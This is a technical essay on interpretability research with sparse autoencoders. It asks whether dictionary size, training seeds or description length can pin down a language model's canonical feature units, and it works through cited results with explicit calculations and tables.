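Leask and colleagues mention earlier work that found GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a cycle. In an idealised version, a feature's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary covers the circle with $n$ equally spaced directions, using one latent at a time.

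A point at angle $\delta$ from the nearest direction has a component of length $\cos\delta$ along it. The best reconstruction keeps that component and misses the rest, so the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. The worst points lie halfway between two neighbouring directions, at $\delta=\pi/n$, which gives

$$\text{worst squared error}=\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right).$$

The error is 0.146 for 8 latents, 0.038 for 16 and 0.0096 for 32. Each further doubling divides it by almost exactly four, and it never reaches zero, so no value of $n$ is a natural place to stop.

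Fixing $n$ doesn't determine the latents either, because rotating all $n$ directions together gives the same error. The directions for $n=8$ can reappear among those for $n=16$, but each latent is then active on an arc of 22.5 degrees instead of 45. Someone who compared only the directions would wrongly conclude that the old latents were unchanged.

Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, can reproduce the circle exactly if two may be active at once. If the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ for each active latent, this dictionary has a loss of 0.02 per point. A dictionary that uses one latent at a time has a loss of 0.01 plus its average error, and this total is below 0.02 with 19 or more latents. A smaller $\lambda$ raises this threshold, but for any positive $\lambda$, a dictionary with enough narrow latents has the lower loss.

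### Do real dictionaries waste latents this way?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and saw the same behaviour. They call features like this circle *manifolds*, meaning curves or surfaces on which the activations vary continuously. The loss could keep improving until dozens of latents covered the circle, and until at least 10,000 covered a higher-dimensional sphere.

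They then modelled how an SAE should divide $N$ latents among its features. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, one more latent saves the same amount wherever it goes, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for all features with any latents at all. It follows that

$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

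When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, returns from refining a feature fall quickly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, doubling the dictionary increases it by only about 62 percent. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents represented 3 million features.

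If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, the model gives the opposite result. One latent reconstructs a feature fully and a second would not improve the reconstruction, so $N$ latents represent the $N$ most common features. A larger dictionary would only add units, as persistence requires. Whether persistence fails therefore depends partly on the shape of the network's features, though the model ignores absorption and assumes that different features occupy perpendicular spaces.

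Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real SAEs are in, but their most important experiment suggests they aren't in the bad one. When the points' distance from the origin could vary between 0.5 and 2, instead of every point lying on the circle or sphere, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. Real features probably vary in strength too.

The way these SAEs activate latents may explain this. A latent with an encoder direction of length 1 turns on when $\rho\cos\delta$ exceeds a threshold, where $\rho$ is the point's distance from the origin. To respond to any point at distance 0.5, it needs a threshold below 0.5. It then also responds to points at distance 2 up to 75 degrees from its direction, so it can't specialise in a narrow arc. An SAE that keeps only the strongest latents might not have this limitation, because the nearest direction gives the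 strongest response at any distance. The synthetic experiments did not include that type.

Evidence from trained models is also mixed. If latents finely cover one manifold, neighbouring latents should point in similar directions. With 32 latents spaced evenly around a circle, for example, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Michaud and colleagues found few pairs this close in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In the SAE they examined more closely, which had 262,000 latents, the close neighbours were dead, meaning they never activated. An SAE trained on an image model had many more close pairs, but these could have been duplicates. A search for such close pairs would also miss coarser coverings, because neighbours have a similarity of only 0.87 when 12 latents cover a circle.

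### Nested dictionaries

The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE also discourage splitting. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first $m_1$ to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\sum_{k}\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_{i\le m_k} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2.$$

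In the punctuation example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for one latent. If punctuation had three specific latents and no general one, the smallest dictionary could include only one of them and would reconstruct most punctuation badly. Keeping the general latent avoids this problem, and the later latents can add the specific parts.

Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that activated on female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on those names, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still activated on the names.

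On Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. They compared the result with an ordinary SAE of the same size, also with 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | Ordinary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The second row measures splitting, and a separate test measured composition. For the largest dictionaries, a meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions of an ordinary SAE and 42 percent in those of a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's latents therefore shared less structure, but still a good deal.

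Bussmann and colleagues also report better scores on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. These scores are now weaker evidence because Chanin audited both tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using them to evaluate SAEs. On one Llama SAE, Chanin found that rerunning one of the tests with new seeds gave noise of about 18 percent of the score when the test removed ten latents. The large gap in absorption doesn't depend on these tests.

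Nesting greatly reduces two symptoms of splitting, but it satisfies persistence only by construction. The first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka SAE persist among the full 65,536 because the smaller dictionary is part of the larger one. A harder test is whether separately trained Matryoshka SAEs of different sizes learn the same latents where they should overlap. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that most scores stayed stable or improved with size, but scores can be stable even if the latents differ.

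The analyst also has to choose the nested sizes. With three levels instead of five, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but reconstruction and the interpretability of the latents got worse. Giving more weight to the larger dictionaries made the results more like those of an ordinary SAE. Drawing the sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixing them, but the analyst then has to choose a probability distribution. The analyst has replaced one number, $m$, with a list of sizes and weights, and on a circle any choice of levels would be arbitrary.

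### Is the stable unit larger than a latent?

A hierarchy might stay the same as the dictionary grows even if its individual levels don't. "Comma" would remain a kind of punctuation however finely the dictionary divided punctuation. But latents that combine several from a smaller dictionary have more than one parent, so the structure is not a tree. When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees linking SAEs of different sizes, they had to assign each such latent to its most similar parent and drop its other links. They caution that the trees don't represent a model's full structure.

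The plane that contains the circle is a better candidate for a unit. The latents span the same plane whether there are 8 or 32 of them, and rotating them within the plane doesn't change what they span. An analyst could treat the plane as one unit and describe a token by its position in it.

Finding the plane from an ordinary dictionary requires knowing which latents belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can fragment a manifold. In *shattering*, each region has its own latent, as on the circle. In *dilution*, redundant groups of latents cover the regions. The paper treats dilution as the more serious problem, because the latents preserve the manifold's geometry but no single latent shows how it is organised. Analysing the latents afterwards recovers only part of that organisation.

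In block-sparse methods, each dictionary entry is a block of several directions that turns on or off as a whole. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that these methods recover, as single units, manifolds that ordinary SAEs break into fragments. But features still split across blocks, even when the data contained no correlations that might encourage splitting. Mixing blocks of different dimensions failed because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training. An analyst who uses blocks of one size must therefore choose their dimension as well as their number.

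### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task because they doubt that any single size gives a complete list of atomic features. In tests on eight datasets, they classified texts by topic, sentiment or language using one latent at a time. Accuracy varied with dictionary size in a different way for each dataset, and no size was best for all eight.

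Their results are better evidence that SAEs fail to find canonical units than that no such units exist. If a network has thousands of features, a dictionary of 768 latents must miss some of them, so finding new latents as a small dictionary grows doesn't rule out that much larger dictionaries would stop gaining them. They studied two language models and no very large SAEs. An SAE can also miss units that do exist. When Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data built from a known tree of features, an ordinary SAE with the right number of latents distorted the more general features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them closely.

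The advice works well when success at the task can be measured. For example, a researcher who wants to detect the sentiment of product reviews can test each dictionary size on labelled examples. But there is no such test when the researcher is looking for concepts that nobody has thought to label, such as an unexpected form of deception. If a suspicious latent appears at 16,000 entries and has no counterpart at 65,000, the researcher can't tell whether it was a mistake that the larger dictionary removed or a real unit that it split.

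Accepting the advice also makes findings harder to accumulate. Two teams that explain the same model with dictionaries of different sizes can't simply combine their lists of latents, because one team's latent may mix several of the other's. Counting a model's features, or calling one of them indivisible, makes sense only for a stated dictionary size. Researchers can still test a conclusion at several sizes. If it holds, that is good evidence for it, even if the latents behind it change each time.

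## Do separate training runs find the same units?

Even at a fixed dictionary size, an SAE's latents depend on the seed, which sets its starting weights. If two seeds give different latents for the same network, the network and the training objective don't fully determine the latents.

### Three kinds of agreement

Claims that units are reproducible can rest on any of these comparisons:

- *Across seeds*: run the method twice on the same network and data, changing only the seed.
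- *Across data*: analyse the same network with different text.
- *Across networks*: train the network itself again from new starting weights, and analyse both copies.

A canonical decomposition must always agree across seeds, because the seed is part of neither the network nor the criterion. It must also agree across two large samples of the same kind of text. But it may legitimately change when the inputs switch from news articles to computer code, because the choice of inputs is part of the question, as the example of the two-by-two identity matrix illustrates.

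Whether different networks must have the same units depends on which of the two meanings of "canonical" applies. If a network's weights determine its units, a second network with different weights can have different units. If the function a network computes determines its units, only networks that compute the same function must share them, and two training runs rarely produce exactly the same function. The further hypothesis that merely similar networks also share units is usually called universality. Dhor and Chen's eigenvalue fingerprint did not support universality, since it classified two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as distinct models.

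*PhysSAE* (2026) distinguishes network seeds from SAE seeds in a study of networks that solve differential equations. Its measure of how localised causal effects are gave stable results across networks, but SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. A summary measure of a decomposition can therefore be reproducible even when the units aren't.

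### Counting shared latents

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines which activations turn it on, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Since the order of latents is arbitrary, they first have to pair them up. The simplest rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents can then share one neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

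$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}.$$

Maximizing total similarity can separate a latent from its closest match. Suppose latent $a_1$ has similarities of 0.95 and 0.60 to $b_1$ and $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.85 and 0.20. Both have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour. The algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ because that totals 1.45, while the other pairing totals 1.15. On real SAEs the choice of rule makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules and found that the sets of matched latents were nearly identical.

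The choice of threshold matters much more. Suppose five latents have matches with similarities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.30:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Share at 0.7 or above | 80% |
| Share at 0.8 or above | 40% |
| Share at 0.9 or above | 20% |
| Mean similarity | 0.71 |

All four describe the same pair of dictionaries. The most common threshold, 0.7, is lenient. It allows two directions to be up to 46 degrees apart, so about half of one direction's squared length can be orthogonal to the other.

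It is still far above chance in a space of 768 dimensions, where a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to the closest of 32,768 others. Chance matters more in small artificial tests. In one test by Song and colleagues, with 20 dimensions, 80 latents and 800 true features, the learned directions matched true ones with a mean similarity of 0.74, while random directions would score about 0.67.

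Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because real activations favour some directions over others. Gerasimov and colleagues used a harder baseline, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations of those latents could still score well. Agreement across seeds therefore depends partly on something the network learned in training, while the plausibility of explanations may not.

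### From 30 percent to 80 percent

Paulo and Belrose (2025) give the best-known evidence of disagreement between runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30 percent of their features. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent.

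In the version published at ICLR 2026, Paulo and Belrose report that larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced this share, while longer training raised it. The share was roughly constant across a model's middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last. These results came from TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which penalises the total strength of the latents, agreed more across runs. That helps explain why Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94 percent of latents in small L1 SAEs on GPT-2.

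The share of latents with no counterpart in other SAEs fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds were added, though nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

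Song and colleagues think that this pessimism is premature, and argue that researchers should treat consistency as a standard goal. If latents change from run to run, the work of labelling them starts again each time, and other teams can't check a claim about a particular latent. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data is private, because outsiders can't inspect the data to check the explanations. They propose a score called PW-MCC, the mean absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions after Hungarian matching. For SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B, they found:

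| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK (limits the average number of active latents) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated (decides separately whether and how strongly to activate) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A mean similarity of 0.80 is compatible with a shared fraction of 30 percent, because a pair with a similarity of 0.65 counts as 0.65 in the mean and as zero in the fraction. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder. But these differences in measures explain only part of the gap. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose's latents had an average similarity of 0.72 when the two matchings agreed and 0.33 when they didn't. The overall average must lie between 0.33 and 0.72, which is below the 0.82 that Song and colleagues report.

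The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries on Pythia-160M and studied the output of a feedforward layer, while Song and colleagues studied the residual stream. Song and colleagues also tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures show what is attainable rather than typical. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was 20 active latents, the lowest they tried, so a sparser SAE might have scored higher.

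The two papers also disagree about L1 SAEs, which were more stable than TopK for Paulo and Belrose but came last in both columns of the table. Dead or rarely active latents may explain the difference. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had more of these latents, and that this lowered the average. Some researchers exclude such latents before comparing runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, counts a latent as alive only if the similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. A consistency score therefore means little unless readers know how dead latents were handled.

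Song and colleagues' updated paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends this, but advises presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. The recommendations are compatible because a high consistency score doesn't rule out a rival decomposition from another method.

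### What only one run finds

Some latents without a counterpart in another run are still interpretable, so any one run can miss an intelligible feature. To measure interpretability, Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use the explanation to predict which texts would activate it. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the predictions based on its explanation were correct for about 87 percent of test texts. Its assigned partner in another run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

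Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them. About 52 percent of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

Unstable latents mostly responded to the surface form of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their explanations and 11 percent of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones. Unstable latents were also active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's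 predictions far more.

Rarity only partly explains why some latents don't recur across runs. For Song and colleagues' TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, similarity between runs rose steadily with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most common latents had counterparts in every run and the rarest in none, but many latents without a counterpart were active more often than widely shared ones.

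### The price of a stable dictionary

Making SAEs agree more often makes them reconstruct worse. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
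| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents. The L1 SAE had almost no unstable latents, but it left 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 percent for the TopK SAE with a limit of 64 active latents. JumpReLU had the best tradeoff here: it cut the unstable share by about two thirds and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance.

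Other methods change the loss or constrain the weights. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse. They also tried archetypal SAEs, which were designed for image models and tie each dictionary direction to examples from the data, but couldn't get competitive reconstruction on text. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be 1, which leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ. On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting dictionaries were more similar across seeds throughout training.

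Analysts can also combine runs after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on two interpretability tests and slightly worse on two others, both of which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using. The main drawback is the computing time needed to train several SAEs to get one. Gerasimov and colleagues add that pooling doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without reconstructing worse.

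Some of these latents became less reproducible during tuning. This suggests that directions that vary between runs can help with reconstruction, and that suppressing them may discard information about the activations.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows that agreement between runs isn't sufficient to make a decomposition canonical. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. It has no random start, so it returns the same directions every time, apart from their signs, unless two directions have equal variance.

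Suppose a network has two features, with directions $p$ and $s$ of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each token contains exactly one of them, equally often, with a strength that varies from token to token. If $q$ is the average squared strength, the matrix that PCA analyses (leaving out the usual subtraction of the mean, which doesn't change the directions here) is

$$M=\tfrac q2\,(pp^{\top}+ss^{\top}).$$

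Its principal directions are the sum and the difference of the features, because

$$M(p+s)=0.8q\,(p+s),\qquad M(p-s)=0.2q\,(p-s).$$

Every run of PCA therefore returns $p+s$ and $p-s$, neither of which is a feature. An SAE with two latents, one active at a time, could recover $p$ and $s$ exactly. A similarity threshold of 0.7 would hide part of PCA's error by counting $p+s$ as a match, since its similarity to both features is 0.89. PCA does worse still under superposition, where there are more features than dimensions, because it returns at most one direction per dimension.

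Two perfectly repeatable methods can also find different units. Dhor and Chen prove that the principal directions can't coincide with the special directions of their layer-to-layer map unless those special directions are all at right angles to each other.

Runs can also agree because they share something besides the network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed. Changing the seed would expose this problem, but not the error in PCA or a preference for absorption that every run shares.

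### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

When two runs disagree, one or both may have stopped at a poor solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and suggest that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes the problem worse. An analyst can test for poor optimisation by training for longer, or by restarting one run from the other's dictionary. If the restarted run reaches a clearly lower loss than before, its original solution was not the best one. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. Insufficient training is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining instability, although runs can also get stuck in local optima that more training doesn't escape.

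If different dictionaries have equally low losses and further training doesn't bring them together, the likely cause is a tie or near-tie. Spare latents can produce ties. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 artificial features, its best-matching latents had a mean similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but separate runs had a PW-MCC of only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and each run kept different ones. Comparing the two scores exaggerates the gap, because the first averages over the 80 best-matched latents and the second over all 160.

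Reducing the dictionary size should remove ties of this kind. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in smaller dictionaries, but that could also be because smaller dictionaries have less room for rare features, which tend to be the least stable.

A third possibility is that the runs find the same subspace but describe it with different directions. The decompositions of the identity matrix differ in this way when its inputs form a round cloud. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but they spanned a similar subspace in each run.

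The unstable latents of real SAEs also covered similar subspaces in different runs, but these were far larger than a plane. Their effective dimension was roughly 450 to 500, about 60 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of a random direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable latent arises this way.

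A more convincing test would compare small groups of latents. The analyst could take a few unstable latents that are active on related tokens, find the latents that replace them in another run, and check whether the two groups span much more similar spaces than random groups of the same size do. If so, the shared space is a better candidate for a unit than any individual latent.

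## Does the shortest description pick out one set of units?

SAE training penalises reconstruction errors and active latents but not extra dictionary entries, which helps to explain why larger dictionaries split features. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a chosen code. It counts the bits for dictionary entries as well as for active latents and numerical precision, so it might determine how large a dictionary should be.

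### Paying for the dictionary

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits to Rissanen's work of 1978, prefers the model that compresses the data most. In a *two-part code*, a sender transmits a model $M$ and then the data $X$ with the model's help. The total length is

$$L(M)+L(X\mid M).$$

For an SAE, the first part of the description is the dictionary, and the second part lists the active latents and their strengths for every token. The receiver uses both parts to rebuild the activations. Description lengths should be compared at a fixed reconstruction error, because a sender who tolerates larger errors can always send less.

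Naming one latent out of $m$ takes $\log_2 m$ bits. Suppose $k$ latents are active per token, each strength takes $B$ bits, and the dictionary's entries have $d$ numbers of $P$ bits each. Spread over $N$ tokens, the cost per token is

$$k\,(B+\log_2 m)+\frac{m\,d\,P}{N}.$$

Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every name and doubles the last term. With 16,384 latents and 8-bit strengths, each active latent takes 22 bits, so splitting latents to double the dictionary at the same error shortens the description only if the number of active latents falls by more than about 4 percent.

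Here are two dictionaries that reach the same error on 4,096-dimensional activations, with entries stored at 16 bits per number:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Active per token | 50 | 40 |
| Bits per token, without the dictionary | $50\,(8+14)=1{,}100$ | $40\,(8+17)=1{,}000$ |
| Total, over 100 million tokens | 1,111 | 1,086 |
| Total, over 20 million tokens | 1,154 | 1,430 |

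The large dictionary gives a shorter total description than the small one for 100 million tokens, but a longer one for 20 million. The totals are equal at about 75 million tokens, where the large dictionary's savings of 100 bits per token equal the bits needed to describe its extra entries. The network is the same in every case, so which dictionary gives the shortest description depends on how much text the analyst wants to describe.

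The point at which the two dictionaries tie also depends on precision. With 4-bit strengths, it moves to 125 million tokens, so the small dictionary gives the shorter description at 100 million. A stricter error tolerance would require more active latents. If the small dictionary then needed 70 and the large one 50, the tie would move to 26 million tokens.

The code in this example also wastes bits by sending the active latents as an ordered list, although their order carries no information. A code for unordered sets needs only $\log_2\binom{m}{k}$ bits to name them, which is 486 instead of 700 for the small dictionary and 521 instead of 680 for the large one. Over 100 million tokens the totals become 896 and 927, so the small dictionary now gives the shorter description. The unordered code is clearly better, but a code that gave common latents shorter names would be better still and could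 change the result again.

### From handwritten digits to language models

Anthropic researchers, in a May 2023 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, suggested defining features as the "simplest factorization" of the activations. They would choose the number of features by counting the information in the codes and the dictionary together. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turned the idea into a procedure for SAEs:

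- Set a maximum error.
- Train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it.
- Round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the error limit allows.
- Calculate the bits needed from how often each latent takes each rounded value, and keep the SAE with the lowest total.

They leave out the length of the dictionary's description, because it becomes negligible per token when the data set is large enough. Only the length of the codes then limits splitting.

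They trained the SAEs directly on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, so the result is about images rather than the inside of a network. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the data set, while the latents of narrower ones resembled small fragments. The strokes are appealing units, but the experiment had no known list of true parts to compare them with.

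Ayonrinde and colleagues compared description lengths for GPT-2 as an illustration, without searching for the best dictionary size. An existing SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but their formula gives about 2,006, which is 1,999 bits to name the entry plus 7 for its strength. One of them explains in the discussion under the online version of *Interpretability as Compression* that they multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The SAE still has the shortest code, but it left 7 percent of the variance unexplained, while the alternatives left none.

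The eight GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained allow a rough test of whether a best size exists. Suppose the sender must bring every reconstruction down to the error of the largest SAE, 1.14, and treats what a smaller SAE missed as Gaussian noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Correcting an error of $E$ then takes $\tfrac{768}{2}\log_2(E/1.14)$ bits per token. With the ordered code, 8-bit strengths, and 16-bit entries spread over the 300 million training tokens, five of the eight come out as follows:

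| Latents | Codes | Correction | Total with dictionary | Total if correction costs half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 619 | 482 | 1,101 | 860 |
| 6,144 | 902 | 198 | 1,100 | 1,001 |
| 24,576 | 969 | 85 | 1,055 | 1,013 |
| 49,152 | 1,000 | 33 | 1,035 | 1,019 |
| 98,304 | 1,079 | 0 | 1,083 | 1,083 |

A dictionary size of 49,152 gives the shortest description, but the smallest dictionary's is only 6 percent longer. The real errors would also take fewer bits to correct than evenly spread noise, which is the hardest kind to compress. If they took half as many, the smallest dictionary would give the shortest description by a wide margin. An analyst could therefore choose either size from the same eight SAEs, depending on how well the code compresses the errors.

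Training many SAEs in order to keep one is expensive, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. Work on dictionary learning outside interpretability puts the charge for entries into the training objective instead. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises

$$\lVert X-DR\rVert_F^2+\lambda_1\lVert R\rVert_1+\sum_k\lVert r_k\rVert_\infty,$$

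where $r_k$ lists the strengths of entry $k$ across the whole data set. The last term is zero for an entry that no example uses, so it acts as a price for adding one. The paper interprets the three terms as the lengths of the error, the codes and the dictionary. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) found that a penalty of this kind gave lower error with fewer entries than a penalty on strengths alone.

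The objective only loosely counts bits. An entry whose largest strength is 10 adds ten times as much to it as one whose largest strength is 1, although both take the same space to store. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly notes that a numerically small weight can still contain a lot of information in its precision.

### When a compound latent is worth its bits

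Ayonrinde and colleagues work out when description length favours splitting. Two features, $A$ and $B$, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both together, so at most one is ever active. Stating whether a latent with frequency $p$ is active takes on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If each feature is present on 10 percent of tokens, the costs are:

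| Both present on | Two latents: active, bits | Three latents: active, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20, 0.938 | 0.19, 0.954 |
| 5% of tokens | 0.20, 0.938 | 0.15, 0.859 |

Sparsity favours the compound latent in both rows. Description length favours it only in the second, and the switch happens when the two features coincide on about 2.5 percent of tokens, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. Description length therefore favours a compound only when its parts occur together often enough, which is a more reasonable rule than always preferring the compound.

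But the rule depends on sending each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this because people interpret latents one at a time and couldn't keep track of all the interactions among thousands of them. A sender interested only in compression would use the fact that $A$ and $B$ tend to coincide. The two dictionaries carry the same information about each token, so the best joint code has the same length for both, 0.848 bits in the second row. Joint coding therefore removes the preference for one dictionary over the other, apart from the bits needed to store a third entry.

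Absorption gives the same result. In the earlier example, a general feature was active on 10 percent of tokens and a specific one on 1 percent, always together with the general one. Sending each latent separately costs 0.550 bits for the true pair and 0.517 for the absorbing pair, so this code favours absorption, just as sparsity does. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, which mentions the specific latent only when the general one is active:

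$$H(0.1)+0.1\,H(0.1)=0.516.$$

They point out that such a code is always shorter than sending two mutually exclusive latents separately. But a code for the absorbing pair can also exploit the exclusivity, since the sender needn't mention the general latent when the specific one is active. That code also takes 0.516 bits, so the two dictionaries tie. Choosing the hierarchical code amounts to assuming that features form hierarchies, which may be a good assumption about language but doesn't follow from description length.

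### Blocks of directions

Description length can also be used to compare different kinds of unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose the number of directions in each block of a block-sparse dictionary trained on DINOv3, a vision model. The description encodes which blocks are active, the coordinates within them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

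Grouping directions into blocks shortens the description mainly because identifying the active units takes fewer bits. If a dictionary has 4,096 blocks of four directions and 10 blocks are active, identifying them takes about 98 bits. For an SAE with the same 16,384 directions, 40 of them active, it takes about 401 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but require more coordinates.

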